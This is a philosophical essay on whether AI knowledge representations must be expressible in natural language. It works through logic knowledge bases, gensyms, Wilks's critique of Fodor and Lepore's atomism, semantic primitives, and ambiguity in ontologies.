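# Must an AI system's internal representations be interpretable in natural language?

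## Symbols, interpretations and three claims about natural language

A knowledge representation is the internal structure that an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses to store what it treats as true and to draw inferences from it. In the early decades of AI research, people mostly wrote these structures by hand, as symbols arranged into something like sentences. Most current systems instead store information as patterns of numbers that a neural network learns in training. Both kinds of representation raise the question of whether their contents must be expressible in a natural language, meaning a language that people grow up speaking, such as English or Mandarin, rather than a notation that somebody designed.

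Yorick Wilks, a researcher on language processing by computer, objected in *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back* to explaining a word's meaning by pointing to an empty symbol that is often the same word in different type. An example makes it easier to discuss whether DOG is anything more than "dog" in capitals.

### A small knowledge base

A knowledge base is a set of sentences, in some formal notation, that together state what a system takes to be true. This one has five:

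```
DOG(fido)
CAT(felix)
CHASES(fido, felix)
for all x: if DOG(x) then ANIMAL(x)
for all x: not (DOG(x) and CAT(x))
```

An English speaker will read these as "Fido is a dog", "Felix is a cat", "Fido chases Felix", "all dogs are animals" and "nothing is both a dog and a cat". DOG, CAT, ANIMAL and CHASES are predicates, which are symbols for properties or relations. The constants fido and felix stand for single things. The notation is first-order logic, with words in place of the usual signs.

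Suppose a user types ANIMAL(fido) as a question. The knowledge base doesn't contain that sentence, so the program looks for a rule whose right-hand side could match it, and finds "if DOG(x) then ANIMAL(x)". It replaces x with fido, which turns the left-hand side into DOG(fido), and searches for a sentence with exactly those characters. It finds one, so it answers yes and can add ANIMAL(fido) to the knowledge base. The program did all this by comparing and copying strings, and needed no information about dogs beyond the five lines.

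Without the rule, the program cannot derive the answer, however obvious it seems to a person. Brachman and Levesque (2005) make the same point in *The Language of First-order Logic* with a similar example, in which Dog(fido) does not by itself yield Mammal(fido) and whoever builds the system has to write in the connection. They call the sentences in the knowledge base explicit knowledge and everything that follows from them implicit knowledge, so ANIMAL(fido) was implicit until the program derived it.

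### Formal interpretations

We need a definition of "follows from" that does not depend on how a particular program searches. Logicians base theirs on formal interpretations. An interpretation consists of a domain D, which can be any non-empty set of objects, and a mapping I, which assigns an object in D to each constant, a set of such objects to each one-place predicate such as DOG, and a set of ordered pairs of them to each two-place predicate such as CHASES.

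Let D contain a certain dog, a certain cat and a tennis ball. Let I assign the dog to fido and the cat to felix. DOG gets the set whose only member is the dog, CAT the set whose only member is the cat, and ANIMAL the set with both of them in it. CHASES gets a single pair, the dog followed by the cat. Now each sentence is either true or false:

- DOG(fido) is true because the object that I assigns to fido is in the set that I assigns to DOG. The same test makes CAT(felix) true.
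- CHASES(fido, felix) is true because the pair (dog, cat) is in the set for CHASES. CHASES(felix, fido) would be false, since the pair in the other order is missing.
- The rule that dogs are animals is true because every object in D is either outside the set for DOG or inside the set for ANIMAL. The cat and the ball are outside the first set, and the dog is inside the second.
- The last sentence is true because no object in D is in both the DOG set and the CAT set.

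Some symbols, such as "not", "and" and "for all", obey the same rules in every interpretation. "Not A" is true exactly when A is false, "A and B" when both are true, and "for all x" when what follows it holds for every object in D. Brachman and Levesque compare these symbols to the keywords of a programming language, and symbols like DOG to the names a programmer makes up. Logic doesn't require DOG to refer to dogs. If an interpretation assigns it the set containing only the tennis ball, DOG(fido) becomes false and "not DOG(fido)" becomes true, but the rule for "not" stays the same. According to the lecture notes *Representing Knowledge Symbolically* (2022), a predicate that looks like an English word can mean whatever its users want it to mean.

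A set of sentences entails another sentence if every interpretation that makes all the sentences in the set true also makes the other sentence true. For example, DOG(fido) and the rule about dogs entail ANIMAL(fido). If the object that fido names is in the DOG set, and the DOG set lies inside the ANIMAL set, then that object is in the ANIMAL set, whatever those sets contain.

Brachman and Levesque give a less obvious example. In a stack of three blocks, the top one is green, the bottom one is not, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. There must be a green block directly on top of a block that is not green. If the middle block is green, it sits on the bottom one, which is not. If the middle block is not green, the top one, which is green, sits on it. The argument uses the meaning of "not" but no facts about colour or stacking.

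This is why the method is useful to engineers. As Brachman and Levesque put it, a program has no access to its user's interpretation. It doesn't need access, because if the sentences are true on that interpretation, so is everything they entail. But more than one interpretation can make all the sentences true, so the sentences alone may not determine which one the user meant.

### The same knowledge without the English

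Lisp, the programming language of much early AI research, has a function called gensym (short for "generate symbol") that creates new symbols. Programmers call these symbols gensyms too. According to *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition*, a gensym's printed name consists of a prefix, G by default, and a number from a counter, and serves only to help people tell gensyms apart by eye. Older versions of Lisp padded the number with zeros, as in G0007, so that every name had the same length and fitted into one word of the machine's memory. Two different gensyms can have the same printed name. In an example from LispWorks' *Function GENSYM* (1996), two calls produce symbols that both print as G100, but Lisp treats them as different symbols.

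Programmers use gensyms to avoid name clashes in Lisp macros, which are pieces of code that write other code. For example, a macro that swaps the values of two variables must write code that holds one value in a third variable. If that variable is named "temp", the macro will work incorrectly for any user who already has a variable called "temp". *Common Lisp Extensions* recommends a gensym for this purpose because it cannot clash with anything the user has written.

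Here is the knowledge base again, with a gensym in place of every predicate and constant:

```
G0034(G0037)
G0035(G0038)
G0036(G0037, G0038)
for all x: if G0034(x) then G0039(x)
for all x: not (G0034(x) and G0035(x))
```

When asked for G0039(G0037), the program finds the rule, substitutes G0037 for x, looks for G0034(G0037), finds it and answers yes. Every other inference also survives, because the program only tests whether two symbols are the same, and the replacement doesn't change the result of any such test. Any derivation from the old sentences can therefore be turned line by line into a derivation from the new ones, and vice versa. The interpretations carry over too, since G0034 can be assigned the set that DOG had, and likewise for the other symbols. The only condition is that different symbols get different replacements. If G0034 replaced both DOG and CAT, the first sentence would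 imply that something is G0034 and the last that nothing is.

Without English words for the predicates, readers lose their grasp of what a representation means. *Representing Knowledge Symbolically* gives this as the reason people borrow English words, which help them remember what they intended. But people may read more into the words than the system can use. In *Some Problems and Proposals for Knowledge Representation*, Wilensky (1984) describes a record for a person with one slot labelled "Name" and another labelled "Address". People see the difference immediately, but Wilensky asks what guarantees that the system will. The usual answer is that the surrounding programs treat the two slots differently. Wilensky accepts that they may, but replies that the meaning is then in the programs and not in the labels.

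### Glosses

Somebody could repair the gensym version by adding the note "G0034: dog". Such a note is a gloss, which is a natural-language statement, of any length, of what a symbol or an internal state represents. A symbol is uninterpreted if nobody has given a gloss for it or singled out an intended formal interpretation. A newly generated gensym is uninterpreted, but once the note is added, G0034 is as well explained as many predicates in working systems.

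A formal interpretation is different from a gloss, though the two are easy to confuse because people generally write interpretations down in words. *Representing Knowledge Symbolically* introduces an interpretation by letting the symbol D refer to the set of all dogs. That phrase is English, but D is assigned a set of animals, which would be the same set if the notes were in Finnish. Two predicates can also be assigned the same set when their glosses differ in meaning. Philosophers often use the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one has the other, an interpretation that follows the facts assigns the same set to both predicates.

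Many symbols have no one-word gloss in English. Brachman and Levesque list IsABetterJudgeOfCharacterThan among their sample predicates. Wilensky's notation, KODIAK, has a symbol for the concept of being a property holder, and Wilensky notes that a system can contain a concept that the language has no word for. The lack of a word does not show that English cannot express what a symbol represents, since a phrase or a paragraph may do it.

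A longer gloss is not always more accurate. Wilensky discusses "bachelor", which textbooks define as a man of marriageable age who has never married. That definition includes Tarzan and Pope John Paul II, and a matchmaking robot that relied on it alone might try to find them dates. The single word evokes a good deal of what speakers know about courtship and marriage, which the writer of a definition has to remember to include.

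### Three claims

People who say that an AI system's representations must be interpretable in natural language may have any of three things in mind:

- The expressibility claim: whatever a system represents can be stated in natural language.
- The dependence claim: an internal symbol has meaning only through its relation to natural language.
- The understanding claim: people can know what a system represents only by stating it in natural language.

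The expressibility claim is similar to its converse, but the two are distinct. *Representing Knowledge Symbolically* argues for the converse, that a human-level AI system will need an internal code able to represent whatever people can say. Such a code could also represent a great deal that can't be put into words, so the converse does not imply the expressibility claim.

The one real link among the three claims is that the strongest version of dependence implies expressibility. If a symbol has meaning only by meaning the same as some natural-language expression, then that expression states what the symbol represents. Expressibility does not imply dependence, as honey bees show. A bee that has found food performs a waggle dance on the comb. *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the code. A run straight up the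 comb means that the food lies in the direction of the sun, a run 90 degrees to the left of vertical means 90 degrees to the left of the sun, and a longer run means a greater distance. Two English sentences at most can state what a dance represents, so expressibility holds. But the dance does not depend on English for its meaning, since bees know no English and were finding food this way long before Karl von Frisch worked out the code.

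The honeybee dance seems to have meaning whether or not biologists describe it, though a defender of dependence might answer that the dance is only a movement and that their descriptions supply the meaning. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* reports that bees that follow the dance acquire a distance and direction they have never flown, and it also credits the dancer with internal knowledge of the route. Lin and colleagues found that dancers with few followers indicated the location less precisely, which makes sense only if the dance can indicate a location incorrectly. The defender could still limit the claim to symbols in machines that people program. *Representing Knowledge Symbolically* does call logical notation "derivative from ordinary language", but that describes the notation's origin, and the same notes leave users free to give its predicates any meaning they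 like.

One example relevant to the understanding claim is a proof too long to read. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. It could, in a sense, be put into words, but Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities did not wait for anyone to read them. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release, once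 dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

So people can know something important about a long formal text without a natural-language account of its steps. It is debatable how much this weakens the understanding claim, because knowing that a proof is valid is less than knowing what its lines are about, and Torres notes that the checks do not explain the proof. Words were also needed at one critical point, the statement of the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that no checker can tell whether the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians mean it, so a person has to read the twenty or so lines that state it. The rest may become readable in time. Within five days a team at Anthropic had a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, though the guide still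 leaves thirteen of its hypotheses unproved.

Even a shade of red poses a problem for the expressibility claim. A screen that mixes red, green and blue light at 256 levels each can show 16,777,216 colours, far more than English has words for. The phrase "the colour with red at 182, green at 74 and blue at 61" singles out one shade, but it will not help a listener pick that shade out of a row of close neighbours, whereas one look at the screen will. Smells are even harder to describe, since everyday speech mostly names them by their source, and "the smell of my grandmother's hallway" is little use to anyone who was never there. The expressibility claim survives these cases if stating a content means singling it out, but fails if it means conveying the content to someone who lacks it. In either case, people can know the shade by sight without a description, which is a difficulty for the understanding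 claim as well.

It would be worrying if the expressibility claim were false and the understanding claim true, because a machine could then hold contents that people could never know. The dependence claim is the main issue in Wilks's argument and in attempts to give symbols meaning through logical structure or contact with the world. The understanding claim is central when researchers try to describe a neural network's learned features in words, and the expressibility claim is central when they look for concepts that no existing word expresses.

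## The argument that a symbol is either a word or an empty token

### McDermott's renaming test

In the 1970s, AI researchers often gave parts of their programs ambitious names. A main loop might be called UNDERSTAND, and a data structure GOAL. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher himself, attacked this habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He called such names "wishful mnemonics" because they record what the programmer hopes the code will do. A researcher who calls a loop UNDERSTAND and then reports that the program understands has assumed what they needed to show.

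McDermott recommended that the researcher instead call the loop G0034, then try to convince himself or anybody else that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later revived the phrase in a list of fallacies about AI, where the lure of such names is third.

The same test works on data. A semantic network is a diagram in which labelled links connect labelled nodes. A network meant to represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind might have an IS-A link from the node HAPPINESS to the node STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the network contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". *Truly Part of You*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, renames everything. Nobody could say whether G1071(G1072, G1073) is about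 hamburgers, apples or happiness, and the deleted names "don't grow back". Yudkowsky also proposes a harder test, deleting the knowledge along with the label. A program that can add will work out the sum of seven and six again after it is deleted, but if the program only stored the sum, a person has to retype it.

Replacing an English name with G1073, like using gensyms in the knowledge base about Fido, leaves every inference intact and changes only how a reader interprets the network. If a programmer admired the network before the change and has doubts afterwards, the admiration must have come from the English. That is worth knowing about the programmer, but it doesn't show that the program had no content.

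McDermott's advice allows for renamed programs that work, because there would be no point in trying to convince people about G0034 if all of them had to fail. The happiness network does deserve suspicion, but the reason is that two nodes and one link support almost no inferences, and the same drawing would do for any pair of things. (A language model is a different case. It learned from English text, so renaming a variable may change how the model behaves as well as what the reader thinks.)

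### The dispute over "dog" and DOG

Wilks used the same device against two philosophers, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore. The quarrel began when the linguist James Pustejovsky proposed that the dictionary inside a language-processing system should have richly structured entries. The entry for "beer" might record that beer is for drinking, so that a program could work out that somebody who wants a beer wants to drink one.

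In *The Emptiness of the Lexicon*, Fodor and Lepore (2011) reject Pustejovsky's argument that words need such complex entries, and defend what they call a sort of lexical atomism. Lexical atomism holds that a word's meaning is a single thing without parts. The simplest atomist dictionary has one line for each word, such as "the meaning of 'dog' is DOG". The chapter had circulated as a manuscript since 1996, and replies from Pustejovsky and Wilks appear directly after it in the same volume.

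The view is more reasonable than that line makes it look. DOG is supposed to be a denotation, the thing a word picks out, so the line means that "dog" picks out dogs. That is a fact about English, since the word could have picked out cats. Barking is a fact about the animals, so somebody who discovers a breed that doesn't bark has learned something about dogs and nothing about the word. An atomist can add that if all of a speaker's beliefs about dogs were part of the meaning of "dog", two people with different beliefs would mean different things by the word, and it would be hard to explain how they could disagree about dogs.

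According to Wilks, Fodor and Lepore do allow entries some complexity, as long as the expansion of one word never depends on the content of its neighbours. Their rule for "want" turns "X wants Y" into "X wants to have Y". That seems fine for an orange or a beer. It also appears to work for "I want a rest", but only because English has the idiom "have a rest", which has nothing to do with possession. The rule gives a muddled result for "I want love". Wilks prefers the rule that X wants to do with Y whatever people normally do with Y. A program can only apply that rule if it can look up what people do with Y, and an entry that contains only BEER doesn't tell it. An atomist could reply that the information about drinking belongs in a store of general knowledge, not in the dictionary. Wilks denies that anyone can firmly separate the two. He is probably right, but this part of the dispute is then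 about where to store information that the program needs in either case.

His main objection is about the capital letters. He asks what a German speaker with no English would learn from a translation of the entry. Translators leave quoted words as they are, which produces these results:

| English sentence | German translation | What the German speaker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "dog" is a dog. | Die Bedeutung von "dog" ist ein Hund. | What the English word means |
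| The meaning of "dog" is "dog". | Die Bedeutung von "dog" ist "dog". | Nothing |
| The meaning of "dog" is DOG. | Die Bedeutung von "dog" ist DOG. | Nothing |

A defender might say that the translator was right to leave DOG alone, because it is an arbitrary name for what "dog" denotes, not an English word. Wilks answers that G00971 would then do just as well, and an English speaker learns nothing from "the meaning of 'dog' is G00971". Had the translator written HUND instead, the German speaker would have understood, but only because DOG was an English word after all. The entry would then be the sentence about "a dog" in different type. Wilks calls DOG a confidence trick because English readers see the word and think of dogs, while the theorist assures them that the name is arbitrary.

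This is a good argument against treating the line about DOG as an explanation. Wilks points out that nobody would need to write such a dictionary, since a rule that puts words into capitals would generate nearly all of it. But I doubt that the argument refutes atomism.

English speakers learn nothing from "the meaning of 'dog' is a dog" either, yet Wilks accepts that sentence as perfectly sensible. A sentence can state a fact even if everyone who can read it learns nothing from it. For the atomist, this sentence states that a relation holds between a word and some animals. Fodor's account of that relation is causal (roughly, dogs cause people to use the symbol), and the German test is irrelevant to that account.

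It is also unclear which sense of "dog" the symbol DOG stands for. Wilks counts 24 entries for "dog" in a basic Collins dictionary. The word can mean a metal support for logs in a fireplace, for example, as well as the animal. If the theorist responds by writing DOG1, DOG2 and so on, Wilks says that this is a new theory and no longer one of simple denotations. That conclusion seems hasty, because a dictionary with 24 atoms for "dog" is still atomist. But a reader would need a gloss for each numbered symbol.

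Perhaps a symbol needs no reader. Fodor proposed that people think in an inner code, the language of thought, and Wilks suspects that DOG is really a basic symbol of that code. He replies that we have no access to such a language and can postpone the question until we find a native speaker. The lack of evidence is a fair objection, but it leaves open whether a code that nobody can read could have meaning.

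### The argument in steps

Wilks did not number his premises, but the German test, the gensym and the dictionary senses fit together like this:

1. A person who looks at a symbol in a knowledge representation either reads it as a natural-language word or does not.
2. If the person reads it as a word, it brings that word's senses with it.
3. If the person does not read it as a word, a gensym could take its place and the person would know no less.
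4. A gensym tells nobody what it represents.
5. So people can learn what a symbol represents only by reading it as a word.
6. A representation is usable only if people can learn what its symbols represent.
7. So people must interpret any usable representation in natural language.

Steps 3 and 4 support the understanding claim, which is roughly the same as step 5. Step 2 partly supports the expressibility claim, since anyone who reads a symbol as a word can state its content by saying the word, but it covers only the symbols that people do read as words. No step supports the dependence claim, which needs the further premise that a symbol has no meaning if nobody can tell from it what it represents.

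This premise is easy to assume without noticing. The German test supports Wilks's claim that the German version of the entry tells a German speaker nothing. But he also describes the atomist's dictionary as "effectively empty of content", and that claim needs the extra premise because it is about the dictionary rather than a reader.

The Linear B tablets give a reason to doubt that premise. Archaeologists found these clay tablets in Crete and mainland Greece, and nobody could read the script until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. Many of the tablets turned out to be palace records of things like sheep and oil, and they surely had that meaning before anyone deciphered them. A defender of dependence can accept this and say that the tablets got their meaning from a natural language, the Greek that the scribes spoke. But then a symbol's meaning doesn't depend on whether anyone can read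 it now. This leaves open the case of a machine's symbol that nobody has ever been able to read, for which the honeybee's dance is a better comparison.

Step 4 also has a gap. People can't learn anything from a gensym in isolation, but working systems rarely use one that way. Suppose a robot stores a new sentence containing G0034 every time a dog walks into the room, and at no other time. Somebody who watches for an afternoon will work out what G0034 is for. The observer may well then use the word "dog", but only after noticing the pattern. Step 4 holds only if it is limited to what people can learn from the name alone, and then the conclusion has the same limit.

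Step 6 depends on who uses the vocabulary. In the position paper *Primitives and Words*, Wilks (1975) says that the only ultimate test of a vocabulary for representing meaning is whether computations that use it succeed. By that test, a vocabulary of gensyms does as well as one of English words, so "usable" has to mean usable by the people who write, check and repair the system. Wilks had a reason to care about these people. In *The Semantic Web*, Wilks (2008) recalls a common complaint in AI that even a neural network that worked did nothing for science if nobody understood what it did. Requiring such understanding is sensible in research, but a machine can run without it.

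Sergei Nirenburg, a computational linguist, disputes step 2 and has debated it with Wilks. He holds that the items in an ontology only look like English words.

### Meaning as other words

The missing premise would follow from Wilks's stated view of meaning: "Meaning, in the end, is best thought of as other words". If a symbol means something only when other words explain it, then a symbol that no words explain means nothing. But this view comes very close to assuming the dependence claim, so the argument depends heavily on how well Wilks can support it.

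The obvious objection is that explaining words with other words is circular. Suppose a dictionary has 50,000 words and defines every word it uses. If you start at any word and keep moving to a word in the current word's definition, you must return to a word you have already visited within 50,000 moves. Wilks accepts that such circles are unavoidable, but thinks the damage depends on their size. Defining "furze" as "gorse" and "gorse" as "furze" doesn't help anyone who knows neither word. But Karen Spärck Jones found in the 1960s that dictionaries rarely contain circles that small, and since people do learn from dictionaries, not every circle can be harmful.

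A larger circle of definitions helps because the reader is more likely to know some of the words in it. A definition of "furze" that mentions a spiny shrub with yellow flowers will work for anyone who knows three or four of those words. But the size of the circle makes no difference to a reader who knows none of the words in the dictionary, which is the core of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's objection to explaining symbols with symbols. Wilks's defence shows that circular definitions can help people who already have a language, but it leaves open whether a machine starts out with one.

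Wilks also argues that the alternatives are worse. The main one is ostension, which means explaining a word by pointing at something. He relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who remarked that pointing at a sample and saying "that is called 'sepia'" helps a learner who already knows that the speaker is explaining a colour word. Otherwise the learner might take "sepia" to be the name of the paper or of its shape. This shows that pointing needs some language around it, but not that language is enough by itself. The sepia example suggests that it isn't, since a person who has never seen the colour will not learn what it looks like from a dictionary.

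Wilks also draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine for the idea that people compare their representations with the world only as wholes, while comparisons between single items stay within the symbols. On this view, no fact about dogs gives DOG its meaning separately from the rest of the system, but the system as a whole can be compared with the world. Wilks's fuller statements accordingly place meaning in how whole structures of representation relate to each other and to the world. The slogan about other words leaves out the world. The fuller view is harder to use against uninterpreted symbols, because a large enough structure of gensyms might also relate to the world as a whole.

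Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, raised a related objection in *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies* (1978), a reply to an earlier paper by Wilks. Winograd distinguishes the question of how symbols relate to the world from the question of how to organise a system of symbols so that it can handle language. A theory that takes words as its basic objects may organise symbols well, but Winograd thinks it leaves their relation to the world "completely unaddressed". A theory that takes concepts as basic does no better, because someone still has to explain how the concepts relate to the world. This objection counts against Fodor's DOG as much as against Wilks.

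Winograd borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who gave the name "Markerese" to the notation some linguists used for writing down meanings. Translating English into Markerese, Winograd writes, explains no more about what meaning is than translating it into French. This is awkward for Wilks, whose own test was a translation into German. The sentence with "Hund" is informative because the German speaker already understands the word. Wilks can explain how meaning passes from one expression to another, but his critics want to know where it came from. Winograd added that technical progress in AI didn't seem to depend on the answer.

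### Primitives as privileged words

Wilks came to his view through practical work on machine translation, where he needed a notation for the senses of words. Semantic primitives are a small set of basic elements, such as CAUSE, MOVE or THING, from which a system builds its descriptions of all other meanings. He learned to work with primitives at the Cambridge Language Research Unit under its founder, Margaret Masterman. In *On Whose Shoulders?*, the text of a 2008 award lecture, Wilks calls her the main intellectual influence in his life and notes that she had been a pupil of Wittgenstein.

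*Semantic primitives* (Spärck Jones, 2007) describes the unit's early model for translation, which sorted word senses into the classes of a thesaurus like Roget's. The model chose between the senses of an ambiguous word by looking for classes that recurred in the text. Each class acted as a primitive, but its members were ordinary words. The unit then moved to a smaller set of primitives and combined them into structured formulas, and Wilks worked out how a program could apply these formulas to running text.

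By 1975 he had about 80 primitives. Wilks gives this formula for "fire at":

```
((*HUM SUBJ) ((*ANI OBJE) ((STRIK GOAL)
  ((gun INST) ((bullet MOVE) CAUSE)))))
```

The formula can be read from the right as follows: a human causes a bullet to move, using a gun as the instrument, with the goal of striking an animate target. An earlier version had THING in place of "gun" and "bullet". Wilks now allowed English words in formulas, provided each word had its own formula elsewhere in the system.

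The condition was a response to the work of Roger Schank, whose diagram for "John shot Mary" contained the word "gun" with no entry behind it. A program using the diagram to look for a gun could not tell that a bow and arrow in the text was the same sort of thing, or whether "colt" meant the pistol or the young horse. The example shows that an English word with no entry is as useless to a program as a gensym. The program relies on the formula, and the word helps the person who reads that formula.

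Once "gun" could stand next to CAUSE, Wilks no longer saw a difference in kind between them. He had defended primitives as something deeper than words, and he now called this a mistake. He thought writing primitives in capitals was convenient but encouraged people to believe that CAUSE referred directly to something in the mind. He argued that a set of primitives was only a small natural language, and that "there is no escape from a natural language". No set could therefore be the correct one, just as English has no correct vocabulary.

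Even if English words would do, Wilks sees a reason to use a small set of primitives. He considers a system that represents "John is at the station" as (AT JOHN STATION). He finds nothing wrong with it in principle, but compares it to a map on the scale of one mile to the mile. Such a system has to add new basic symbols as fast as it takes on new sentences, and it cannot state any generalisations about them. A small vocabulary avoids this. Wilks also had some evidence that his choice of primitives was sensible. Researchers at the System Development Corporation had put Webster's Third International Dictionary on tape and counted the words used in its definitions. Leaving out very common words such as "a" and "the", the top 80 were close to his own list.

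In a footnote to the 1975 paper, Wilks grants that forms other than language may explain how people reason about position in space or about numbers, and that vision involves reasoning that cannot be linguistic because dogs have it too. His claim is about the kind of reasoning a reader needs to understand a newspaper editorial. It does not cover a robot's internal map of a room, so at this stage he was not defending the dependence claim for every symbol in every machine. In another footnote, he allows that the experiments on human memory then available are compatible with people storing meanings as binary numbers.

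Wilks (1976), in *Philosophy of language*, argued that Wittgenstein had been a good influence on attempts to formalise the content of language, and that Richard Montague, who treated English itself as a formal language, had been a bad one. A 1977 paper, which Spärck Jones summarises, compares primitives to English pound notes. A note carries a promise to pay, and its owner can exchange it for other things, but never for gold. Similarly, people can restate a primitive in other terms but will never reach a pure concept underneath. The comparison is apt, but it has a consequence that Wilks may not have wanted, since pound notes have value because people can trade them for things other than money, such as bread and coal.

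By 2008 Wilks had broadened the claim and was directing it at the Semantic Web, a plan to add machine-readable content to web pages and organise it with ontologies. He maintains that natural language is people's primary way of conveying meaning, and that formalisms, mathematics and codes are all "parasitic" on it because they could not exist without it. He traces the opposite assumption to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, whose 1969 work treated predicates as formal objects that resemble English words but have none of their vagueness and cannot gain new senses. Against this he cites Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common knowledge in logical form, in which predicates stopped meaning what the coders had meant by them 20 years earlier.

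If that is right, it is the best support for step 2 in any of these papers, because it describes what happened to predicates in use rather than what a reader feels on seeing a gensym. People who kept reading the predicates as English let them change as English words do. It is weaker support for the broader claim, which is about where formalisms came from rather than what gives each symbol its meaning.

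In the 2008 papers, Wilks still treats primitives as privileged words, which he calls aristocrats among words, and considers them as ambiguous as the rest. By then he wanted programs to build ontologies from large collections of text, instead of having experts declare what the primitives meant, so that even the most abstract terms would stay connected to how people use them. Wilks writes that the predicates in logical systems look and function like words "because, in the end, they are words".

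Someone who thinks that an uninterpreted symbol can have meaning needs to say where the meaning comes from, if not from words. There are three main answers:

- The logical relations between a symbol and all the others in the system may restrict what it can stand for, whatever its name.
- A symbol may be about dogs because sensors, actions or a causal history connect it with dogs.
- A neural network may hold its content in learned patterns of numbers, which had no English names to lose in the first place.

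## Whether predicates that look like English words are English words

Most people who build knowledge bases would say that DOG is a formal object that somebody has defined, and that it happens to resemble an English word without sharing the word's ambiguity. They would therefore reject the choice Wilks offers them between treating DOG as the English word and treating it as an empty token. Wilks traces their assumption to McCarthy and Hayes and calls it the standard one in AI.

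The assumption matters most for ontologies, which in computing are organised sets of categories and relations with rules about how they connect. In *Comment #13*, a message to a mailing list about a standard ontology, Adam Pease (2000) wrote that words can be ambiguous because people use them differently, but that terms in an ontology "must have unique definitions".

Nirenburg and Wilks debated this issue in a dialogue, *What's in a Symbol* (2001). *Formal Ontology and the Needs of Ontological Semantics*, a chapter of Nirenburg and Raskin's book *Ontological Semantics*, quotes Wilks's question from it: "can predicates of a representational language avoid ending up ambiguous as to sense?" If they can't, he reasons, a representation language is like a natural language, and nobody can understand a representation without knowing the sense of each symbol. Words gain new senses all the time, and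 he doubts that a notation that borrows words can avoid this.

Nirenburg and Raskin answer that the builders of an ontology define its labels for a computer to use. The computer never compares the label WINDOW with the English word "window". They grant that a person reading the label may give it a sense its author did not intend, but "the computer has no capability of doing so".

This is right about a program like the one that answered questions about Fido. But an ontology can still be ambiguous, because people write it.

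### One symbol, two authors

Wilks once reviewed a paper that proposed a coding scheme made of "universal words". Its first example was (Drink > liquor), which the paper explained as "drink is a type of liquor". The symbols and the explanation suggest opposite rules:

```
for all x: if LIQUOR(x) then DRINK(x)
for all x: if DRINK(x) then LIQUOR(x)
```

The symbols suggest the upper rule, which is broadly true in ordinary English. The explanation suggests the lower one, which implies that milk is liquor. Wilks wondered whether "liquor" was a misprint for "liquid", in which case the explanation would be true and the symbols misleading. It is hard to tell, because "drink" can mean anything drinkable or only alcohol, and "liquor" can mean anything distilled or only the distilled liquids that people drink. Wilks demands that people who deny that these predicates are English words at least say which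 sense of the English word each one has.

That is a fair demand, and a careful builder can meet it with a gloss, such as "DRINK: any liquid that people drink, alcoholic or not". But other people then have to keep to the gloss. Suppose one author follows it and writes that milk is a drink. Another author, who works on licensing law and has not looked at the gloss, writes that shops need a licence to sell drink:

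```
for all x: if MILK(x) then DRINK(x)
for all x: if DRINK(x) then NEEDS-LICENCE(x)
```

When asked about a carton of milk, the program answers that the shop needs a licence to sell it. Two people wrote rules using the symbol "drink" in different senses. The program has only the one symbol, so it did not confuse the senses. It applied both rules correctly and reached a conclusion that neither person believes.

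In *Ontological semantics, formal ontology, and ambiguity* (2001), Nirenburg and Raskin make a more careful claim than Pease's. They do not say that ontologies are free of ambiguity, only that ontological concepts are distinctive because people construct them and define them openly, so that "no human background knowledge can operate unintentionally to introduce ambiguity". That is true while the program runs, but the licensing author's background knowledge of English did introduce ambiguity unintentionally while the ontology was being written. The English name DRINK did some harm because it made the gloss seem unnecessary. If the concept had been named G0041, the same author would have had to look up the gloss before adding a rule.

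### How many concepts to have

Glosses don't help with the earlier decision of how many concepts the ontology should have. Nicola Guarino, a researcher on formal ontology, criticised Mikrokosmos, an ontology that follows Nirenburg and Raskin's approach, for having a single concept WINDOW for both the opening in a wall and the thing that fills it. A burglar might break the thing that fills the opening, then climb through the opening. In Guarino's view, nothing has the properties of both.

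A small example brings out the risk:

```
for all x: if WINDOW(x) then ARTEFACT(x)
for all x: if WINDOW(x) then OPENING(x)
for all x: not (ARTEFACT(x) and OPENING(x))
```

Together these sentences entail that there are no windows, so adding a particular window to the knowledge base creates a contradiction. The builders can split WINDOW into two predicates, or drop the last sentence and lose a check that might have caught mistakes elsewhere.

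Nirenburg and Raskin defend keeping WINDOW as a single concept that covers both the opening and the artefact. They point out that a book is both an object and its contents, and that a school is both an organisation and a building. If ontology builders split every such case, they may also have to split EAT according to whether people use a fork, chopsticks or their fingers. But Nirenburg and Raskin's main evidence is that apparently every language uses the same word for the opening and the artefact. This is in tension with the claim that ontologies are independent of language, because they decided what a computer's concept should cover by looking at how people use words.

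Nirenburg and Raskin are more convincing about walls. Italian has *muro* for an outside wall and *parete* for an inside one, where English has only "wall". An ontology modelled on Italian would have two concepts, and the English word would then have two senses that no English speaker has noticed. An ontology modelled on English would have one. Because the two languages divide walls differently, the builders can't simply copy the words of a language. Nirenburg and Raskin suggest comparing how much each choice would add to the dictionary entries. If Italian were the only one of ten languages to make the distinction, splitting the concept would add a sense to the entry for "wall" in the other nine. Keeping it whole would add a condition to two Italian entries. The concept WALL is therefore not quite the English word, even if the two coincide, because the builders chose it for a reason that has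 nothing to do with English.

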